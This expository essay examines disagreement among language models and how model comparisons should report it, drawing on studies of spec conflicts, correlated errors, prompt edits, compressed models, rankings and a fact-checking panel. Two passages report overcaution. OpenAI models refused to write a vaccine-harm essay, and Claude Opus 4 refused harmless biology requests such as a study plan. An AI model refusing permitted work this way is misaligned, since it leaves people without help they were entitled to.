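If trained policies cause some disagreements, models should disagree most where their developers' written rules are unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, an internet company asks whether it should charge low-income communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied, and Claude Opus 4 scored each reply on both values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

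The most informative comparison involves five OpenAI models that share one set of written rules, OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models checked their replies against the spec, and the majority decided whether each reply passed. All five models failed on 1.1 percent of randomly sampled requests, 5.1 percent of requests that divided them, and 9.7 percent of requests where they disagreed most.

These cases showed two kinds of problem in the Spec. First, its principles sometimes conflicted. The Spec requires models to assume good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm, so when a request could be dangerous but might be legitimate research, any answer violates at least one of these principles. Second, some of the wording was open to interpretation. On the pricing question, one model argued for equity and another for the market, and neither clearly kept to the "objective point of view" that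 the Spec requires.

Disagreement is a useful but rough guide here. Even where the models disagreed most, at least one of the five passed in about 90 percent of cases, so most disagreements didn't expose a rule that no model could follow. The cases where all five failed do need a common cause. At least one model failed on 82 percent of the requests that divided the OpenAI models. If the five had failed independently at equal rates, all of them would have failed together on only about 0.2 percent of those requests, compared with the roughly 10 percent observed. A contradiction in the Spec would explain the excess, but so would judges who object to almost any answer on a sensitive subject. The judges agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42), and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48 percent of replies while o3 flagged 36 percent.

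Agreement between models didn't guarantee that they complied with the Spec either. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues count this as a violation because the Spec says that no topic is off limits, though its emphasis on factual accuracy arguably supports refusing.

Some of the differences were between companies. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility and OpenAI's models to efficiency, as differences in company policy would produce. But models from the same company also share training data and methods, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues acknowledge in a summary of their study that gaps in the rules may not be the only cause of the differences.

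### When models make the same mistakes

Other evidence suggests that models are very similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used records from two public leaderboards to count how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
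|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. The errors of the best models, which people are most likely to compare, may therefore be the least independent.

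The comparison with random choice overstates the resemblance because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, especially for accurate models, because they would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with those of people. The models' deviations from the human ratings typically correlated with each other at around 0.65. Nobody had published answers to this task, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. But all the models were compared with the same human ratings, so an odd human rating would make every model seem to err in the same direction and raise the correlation.

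### Edits that bring models closer together

Editing a prompt doesn't necessarily make models disagree more. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. On the original posts, pairs of models gave the same verdict 70.8 percent of the time on average. The table shows how eleven kinds of edit changed that figure.

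| Edit | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Trivial changes, such as a remark about the weather | +0.4 |
| Retelling in the first person, without the forum's jargon | +3.0 |
| Retelling in the third person | −0.8 |
| Cues that the narrator was right | +1.7 |
| Cues that the narrator was wrong | −0.5 |
| All edits | +0.6 |

These changes are small and come without margins of error, so the safest reading is that the edits left agreement about where it was. That is surprising given how many verdicts they changed. The two kinds of retelling altered 24.3 percent of verdicts, well above the 4 to 13 percent at which the models contradicted themselves on identical prompts. (The retold versions also came with differently worded instructions and labels, which may account for some of this.)

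An edit can change the models' verdicts without creating new disagreement among them. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. After an edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the same three blamed him.

Agreement rose by 1.8 points on posts where at least one model changed its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that many of these changes came from a lone dissenting model joining the majority.

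Other changes affected some models much more than others. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts on a sample of unedited posts, but 11 percent of Claude's. GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same.

### How models can share answers but change different ones

Models pick the same wrong answers, yet their results changed on different questions in the experiment that put nonsense text before questions. These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The answer to an ordinary question depends on which option the model scores highest, while the effect of an edit depends on how large that option's lead is and how much the edit changes that lead.

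Suppose two models choose the same options on two questions. Model A's choice leads the runner-up by 0.5 on the first question and by 3 on the second, while model B's leads by 3 on the first and 0.5 on the second. An edit that reduces every lead by 1 changes A's answer to the first question and B's answer to the second. The models now disagree on both questions, even though the edit reduced their leads by the same amount.

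Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found that the size of the right option's lead does matter in two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and tested six rewritten versions of each. Three quantities predicted which rewrites would cause an error: the right option's lead on the original question, how far the rewrite shifted the model's internal state, and how much that shift grew or shrank over a few later layers. A score combining them ranked a rewrite that caused an error as riskier than one that didn't 95 percent of the time for Qwen and 91 percent for Gemma. For Qwen, the lead alone gave the correct ranking 87 percent of the time.

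The same few quantities predict errors in both models, even though each model has its own close calls. Changes on different questions are therefore poor evidence that the models use different rules, though this doesn't establish that they use the same one. Many of the errors also depended on incidental details. When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen the answer options in four orders, 28 of 32 harmful rewrites caused an error in only one order.

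Without access to a model's internals, researchers can use repeated runs as a proxy for the lead, because a model's verdict will vary between runs when its lead is small. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimate that a model's verdict was about twice as likely to change after an edit on posts where it had varied a lot between identical runs as on posts where it had been steady. This could also explain why the dissenting model tended to join the majority, if its lead was already small, though nobody has tested this.

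### What agreement can mean

Agreement also has several possible causes. Some of the radar programs failed together because they shared a false rule of geometry. The cause is less clear in the LeetCode study, where all six models split the text at spaces when the prompt asked for sequences of "non-space phonemes". They may have shared a correct rule, since that solution still works, or a shortcut, such as splitting at spaces whenever a prompt mentions segments of a string. They may also have remembered a published problem and its solution.

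Changing "non-space" to "non-comma" would help to tell these apart. The phrase "Hello, my name is John" has two sequences without commas, so a model that follows the description should write a program that returns 2. A model that relies on the shortcut or on memory may still write one that returns 5. Telling the shortcut from memory requires a new, unpublished problem with the same cue, because the shortcut would still work there but memory of the published solution would not help.

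Memorization is a particular concern with leaderboards. Both of those that Kim and colleagues used draw on MMLU, a published test whose questions and answers may have been in models' training data. On the original questions, memorization would mostly make models agree on right answers, so it is a less plausible explanation for shared wrong ones. But when an edit changes the right answer, models that repeat the old one from memory will all make the same mistake. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced this risk by using posts from January to March 2025, which were less likely to be in the models' training data.

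### What outputs can establish and what needs access to internals

With enough repeats and well-chosen edits, a researcher can establish from outputs alone whether one model depends on a cue more than another, at what point each model's answer switches, and whether the difference persists when the prompt prescribes the form of the reply. That may be enough for someone choosing a model. Outputs can also rule out some explanations. For example, if two models often disagree in both directions as a cue grows stronger, and chance can't account for it, different thresholds alone can't explain the disagreement.

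Answers alone can't identify a model's internal rules, because different computations can produce the same answers to every prompt in a test. The cause of a disagreement may also lie outside the model, and a user wouldn't see this from the answers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 refused harmless biology requests that Claude Sonnet 4 answered, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology. They attribute the difference mainly to a classifier that Anthropic had added to Opus to screen for biological risks.

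Access to models' internals allows more direct comparisons. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) ran the same text through two open models and trained a program to describe both models' internal states with one dictionary of features, some shared and some reserved for one model. In GPT-OSS-20B they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text that had no counterpart in the other model. Strengthening or weakening this feature switched the refusals on or off, which comes close to observing a trained policy directly. But the method always reserves some features for each model, so a feature's being labeled "exclusive" is weak evidence by itself that the other model lacks it. In tests on artificial data, the method found more of the real differences than the standard method but also produced more false positives.

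*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) may be the most promising lead on hidden task assumptions. It studied 13 models from three families and found that some of their internal components produce signals that can be translated into words describing the task. For example, when the prompt is an unfinished sentence about the capital of Japan, one of these words is "cities". If this also works on altered prompts, a researcher could check before two models answer whether they have interpreted the same prompt as different tasks.

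So far, such methods have mostly worked on small open models and simple tasks. All six models in the LeetCode study are closed, so outsiders can test only their behavior.

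## Reporting disagreement in a model comparison

Someone choosing between closed models has to rely on published results, which usually give one accuracy score per model. A disagreement figure helps only if readers also know how many models were compared and how often each one gives different answers to the same prompt.

### What a single score hides

Developers often release compressed versions of their models, which store the weights at lower precision and need less memory. They usually cite a nearly unchanged benchmark score as evidence that compression did no harm. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, took 1,707 comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Across all 145, the median share of questions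 that changed between right and wrong was 7.2 percent.

The most extreme of these cases had 198 questions, and compression turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into right ones. The score stayed the same although a third of the results had changed. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a set this small, so this case isn't typical. Over all 1,707 comparisons, the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, and the median share of questions whose results changed was 12 percent. These shares include any changes that would have occurred from rerunning the original model.

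Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. No publisher had said in advance how small a difference would count as equal, and none had released the question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim. Singh says the claims are hard to check but doesn't call any of them false. The more two models disagree, the more questions it takes to show that their accuracies match. If they disagree on 12 percent of questions, it takes about 1,855 questions to show that their accuracies are within 2 points of each other, even if their true accuracies are identical.

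Hidden differences can matter a great deal to people who use models as research assistants. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug study in which software annotators read patients' notes for side effects. The true effect was 1.0 on their scale. An annotator that was right 85 percent of the time and made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two others were right about 94 percent of the time, but their estimates were further off, at 0.37 and 1.43, because one missed side effects mainly in treated patients and the other mainly in untreated ones.

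Yang and Wang found a similar problem with real data when they had eight models grade the essays from a trial of a school literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 in the original study, which used human graders. They also report that models scoring above 60 percent on MMLU-Pro disagreed on 16 to 38 percent of its questions. That range counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, so it isn't comparable with figures based on passes and failures.

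### Rankings that change with the prompt

Many readers of a comparison only want to know which model came first. Romanou and colleagues tested whether harmless edits change the order by ranking six open-weight models (three Qwen and three Llama) on each benchmark before and after one edit. The ranking changed in 63 percent of cases.

The 63 percent covers everything from two near-equal models trading places to a complete reshuffle. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, shows how large the changes were. In a list of six, it drops to 0.94 if two neighbours swap and to 0.66 if one model moves three places. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation changed the order only a little, with average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no solved examples. Putting quotation marks or blank lines around the question, a trivial edit, changed the order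 much more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

Rankings change because edits affect some models more than others. The table shows how many points four of the models lost to the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding around the question | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
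| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were not among the six ranked models, so the 63 percent figure doesn't describe leading commercial models. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once. Some of the rankings would presumably have changed if they had rerun the original questions, but nobody can tell how many from a single run.

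The chance that a ranking changes also depends on how many models it includes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested a different change, replacing expert annotators' answer key with one from crowdworkers. The two groups disagreed on 23.6 percent of the items on which each was internally unanimous, but the ranking of six models stayed the same. Jha estimates that a swap of this kind would move at least one model in 28 percent of six-model rankings, 86 percent of ten-model rankings and nearly all twenty-model rankings, because more models leave smaller gaps between neighbours. A report should therefore give the chance that a particular pair of models changes places, which doesn't depend on how many others are on the list.

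### Did five models really split on two-thirds of fact-checks?

In May 2026, the fact-checking company Lenz reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that five frontier models split on 67 percent of 1,000 claims submitted by its users. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot isn't enough. In the latest version, from August, Lenz's chief executive and two coauthors report a split on 63 percent of 997 claims (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026). To their credit, they published the claims, the prompt and every verdict.

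The fall from 67 to 63 percent doesn't show that models are converging, because the August version used new claims, newer models and a new prompt. It also had five verdict categories (True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False) instead of the first version's four. The table shows the distance between the two verdicts furthest apart on each claim.

| Widest gap among the five verdicts | Claims | Share |
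|---|---|---|
| none | 365 | 37% |
| one step, such as True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| two steps | 123 | 12% |
| three steps | 75 | 8% |
| True and False | 34 | 3% |

In most splits, the models chose neighbouring categories. If a claim is right except for one date, one model might call it True and another Mostly True without disagreeing about any fact. On a two-category scale, they would have agreed. A better measure of serious disagreement is the 23 percent of claims on which two models were at least two steps apart. Jordanov and colleagues caution that some of those gaps may also come from different ideas of what "Mixed" means.

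Some models also use the middle categories much more than others. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research rated 32 percent of claims True and 28 percent Mostly True, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 60 percent True and 7 percent Mostly True. The two would disagree on at least 40 percent of claims even if they ranked them in the same order from truest to falsest. They actually disagreed on 51 percent.

Comparing five models at once also inflates the headline figure of 63 percent, which includes every claim on which at least one model differed from the rest. The published figures imply that a typical pair of models gave different labels on about 36 percent of claims, ranging from 24 percent for Gemini and Grok 4.5 to 51 percent for Gemini and Sonar. For someone deciding whether to switch from one chatbot to another, the figure for that pair is more useful.

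Each model judged each claim only once, so the report can't show how much a model would disagree with itself if asked again. All five could search the web, which gives their answers another reason to vary. Claude Fable 5 returned no usable answer on 145 claims, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied 142 of the missing verdicts, which the results list under Fable's name.

Jordanov and colleagues argue that at least one model must be wrong on every claim that splits the panel, because only one category can be the most accurate. This does not follow if a claim has more than one reasonable reading. One of their examples is the claim that slavery is illegal in every country, which two models rated False, two Mostly True and one True. The answer may depend on whether "illegal" means that no country's law allows people to own slaves or that every country makes slavery a crime.

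### A reporting template

Most of these problems come from missing information that a short report could include. Before any results, it should state:

1. The original and edited prompts, with at least one pair in full, and the number of separate problems they come from.
2. The models in the panel, with exact versions, dates and settings, and any substitute models.
3. The answer key and the software that applies it. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's replies, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.
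4. The number of runs per prompt, and how the report counts refusals and unreadable replies.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network that includes the United States, the European Union and Japan, recommends scoring every model the same way. It allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find each model's best performance. But a study of disagreement has to use the same prompts for all of them.

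In this invented example, two models, A and B, each attempt 200 programming problems five times with the function name shown and five times with it masked. The intervals are also invented, but are about as wide as they would be with 200 problems.

| | Name shown | Name masked | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 84% | 70% | −14 (−19 to −9) |
| Accuracy of B | 80% | 66% | −14 (−19 to −9) |
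| A disagrees with itself | 5% | 18% | +13 (+10 to +16) |
| B disagrees with itself | 7% | 22% | +15 (+12 to +18) |
| Average repeat disagreement | 6% | 20% | +14 (+11 to +17) |
| A and B disagree | 18% | 34% | +16 (+11 to +21) |
| Excess disagreement | 12% | 14% | +2 (−3 to +7) |
| Chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) | 0.39 | 0.22 | −0.17 (−0.31 to −0.03) |

Disagreement between the models rose by 16 points, but 14 of those points match the rise in how often each model disagreed with itself. Only 2 points are left. A fair report would carry a sentence like this:

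> Models A and B reached different verdicts on 34 percent of prompts when the function name was hidden, up from 18 percent when it was visible. But each model also became less consistent with itself. Disagreement beyond what this inconsistency would produce rose only from 12 to 14 percent (95 percent interval for the change: −3 to +7 points).

This one would overstate the result:

> Hiding the function name nearly doubled disagreement between the models, revealing that they make different assumptions about the task.

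The first half of the second sentence is accurate, but the second half doesn't follow, because two models that became equally erratic would produce almost the same increase. The example also doesn't show that masking left the difference between the models unchanged, since the interval includes an increase of 7 points. Anyone who wants to claim that nothing changed should decide beforehand how large an increase would matter, as Singh recommends for compressed models. If the limit were 5 points, this experiment would be too small to support the claim.

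The fall in kappa could also mislead readers, because it reflects the models' lower consistency. With these figures, kappa between two runs of the *same* model would fall from about 0.80 to 0.54.

The raw 34 percent still belongs in the report, because that is how often a customer who replaced A with B would see a different verdict. The customer should also know that running A a second time would change 18 percent of verdicts. For many readers, the most important result in the table will be that both models became much less reliable when the name was hidden.

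The template ends with a few examples of what the models did differently. Suppose one problem asks for the position of the largest number in a list, and the original function name is `firstLargest`. With the name hidden, the prompt no longer specifies which position to return when two numbers tie for largest. All five of A's programs return the first position, and four of B's return the last. Those four programs fail the original tests, even though returning the last position is reasonable given the altered prompt. The report should list problems like this separately and give the totals with and without them.

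Software can already produce some of these figures. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) describes a web app that separates agreement between repeated runs of one model from agreement between different models. To compare models, the app can use each model's latest run or its most accurate one. The most accurate run is a poor choice for measuring disagreement because picking it after seeing the scores selects partly for luck, which using every run avoids.

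### Should every evaluation report on a whole panel?

Ismailov and Asanova conclude that evaluators should test prompts with and without their anchors and "report ensemble-level consistency, not single-model snapshots", where the ensemble is the panel. Testing both versions is good advice, but a figure for the panel is a poor replacement for individual results. A panel whose models fail every prompt is perfectly consistent, and someone who can buy only one model needs to know how that model did. Panel figures are useful alongside individual results, though even then they are open to several objections.

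The most obvious objection is cost. An ordinary comparison of two models on 200 prompts takes 400 runs, while the invented example takes 4,000, or 1,600 with two runs per prompt instead of five. But some of the data already exists. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run produces a result for each question, which evaluators routinely discard after calculating the total. Its archive contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Singh's comparisons also used existing records. Evaluators could therefore report disagreement on the original prompts at almost no cost and pay for edits and repeats on a smaller sample. This answers the objection better for large organisations than for a researcher with a small budget who wants to test an expensive reasoning model.

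A figure for the whole panel also depends on which models are in it, and it goes out of date as soon as a company replaces one of them. Reporting every pair separately solves most of this problem, because the figure for models A and B stays the same when somebody adds model C. If the evaluator also publishes the verdict on each prompt, other people can add newer models later, provided they have the same prompts and answer key.

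Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly measure memory. According to NAAIMES, keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, keeps its live questions private but publishes its methods, its results and some sample questions that don't count towards the score. An evaluator measuring disagreement could do the same, publishing verdicts under question numbers, without the text, so that anyone could recalculate every row of the invented table. But readers couldn't check whether a disputed question was ambiguous, so they would have to trust the evaluator's choice of examples. Private questions also aren't fully private if the evaluator has to send them to the companies being tested. M-GATE sends some of its questions under providers' standard terms.

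The most serious objection is that readers will treat agreement as proof. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting couldn't be used to tell which one. The paper attributes voting's poor result to shared errors. Weaker models outvoting the best one may also explain some of it, and nobody could have been sure which model was best without the answer key.

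Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily make their errors less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. Consensus can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing the answer most models agree on can work better than choosing it with a model trained to score reasoning steps, and its analysis implies that this depends on the models making different errors. A report should therefore give accuracy alongside agreement. If it has no answer key, it should label the majority verdict as such and not use it to mark the other models wrong.

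None of these objections is a reason to leave disagreement out. They are good reasons not to compress it into one panel score.

### When to fix the prompt and when to blame the model

Much disagreement comes from the test itself. *Doc2CI* (2026) had language models write configuration files for services that build and test software automatically. It then examined 86 cases in which some models' files closely matched a reference file and others' were very different. Only 18 (21 percent) involved a plainly broken output, such as an essay instead of a file. In other cases, the description allowed several valid files, the outputs were valid but written differently, or the reference was the wrong kind of file. The share of real failures would probably be higher in a study that runs programs against tests, because comparing text penalises valid alternatives. Still, the *Doc2CI* results show why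 somebody should read a sample of disagreements before ranking models by them.

Reading the disagreements can also expose a faulty question. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes an unusual pattern of disagreement between reviewers that led to a defective benchmark question. Checking the source and its translations confirmed the fault. Because the pattern appeared in Bengali, it could easily have been blamed on the models' weaker command of the language.

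If competent readers could reasonably understand a prompt in more than one way, the evaluator should rewrite it and run the models again. For the claim about slavery, the new prompt should specify whether "illegal" refers to ownership or to criminal law. If the models then agree, the original disagreement shouldn't count against any of them. If a model still answers according to a reading that the new prompt rules out, that is a fault in the model.

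Other disagreements need no rewriting. Another claim in the Lenz report is that a particular dataset on gender equality contains a field with a certain name. Anyone can check this by opening the file, yet the models' verdicts ranged from True to False. The evaluator should do so and give a lower score to the models that got it wrong. A model should also lose marks if, over repeated runs, it changes its answer after an edit that preserves the meaning, or fails to change it when an edit clearly alters the meaning. If its verdict varies on the *same* clear prompt, the report should record that as unreliability, since the variation reveals little about what the model assumed.

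The choice of model also depends on who writes the prompts. A company that sends the same instructions to a model thousands of times a day can add the missing sentence once, so the model's guess about it matters little. A company that runs a public chatbot can't rewrite its customers' questions, so it has good reason to prefer the model that usually picks the reading its customers intend, or asks when it can't tell. It also has good reason to test this on a sample of their real questions.
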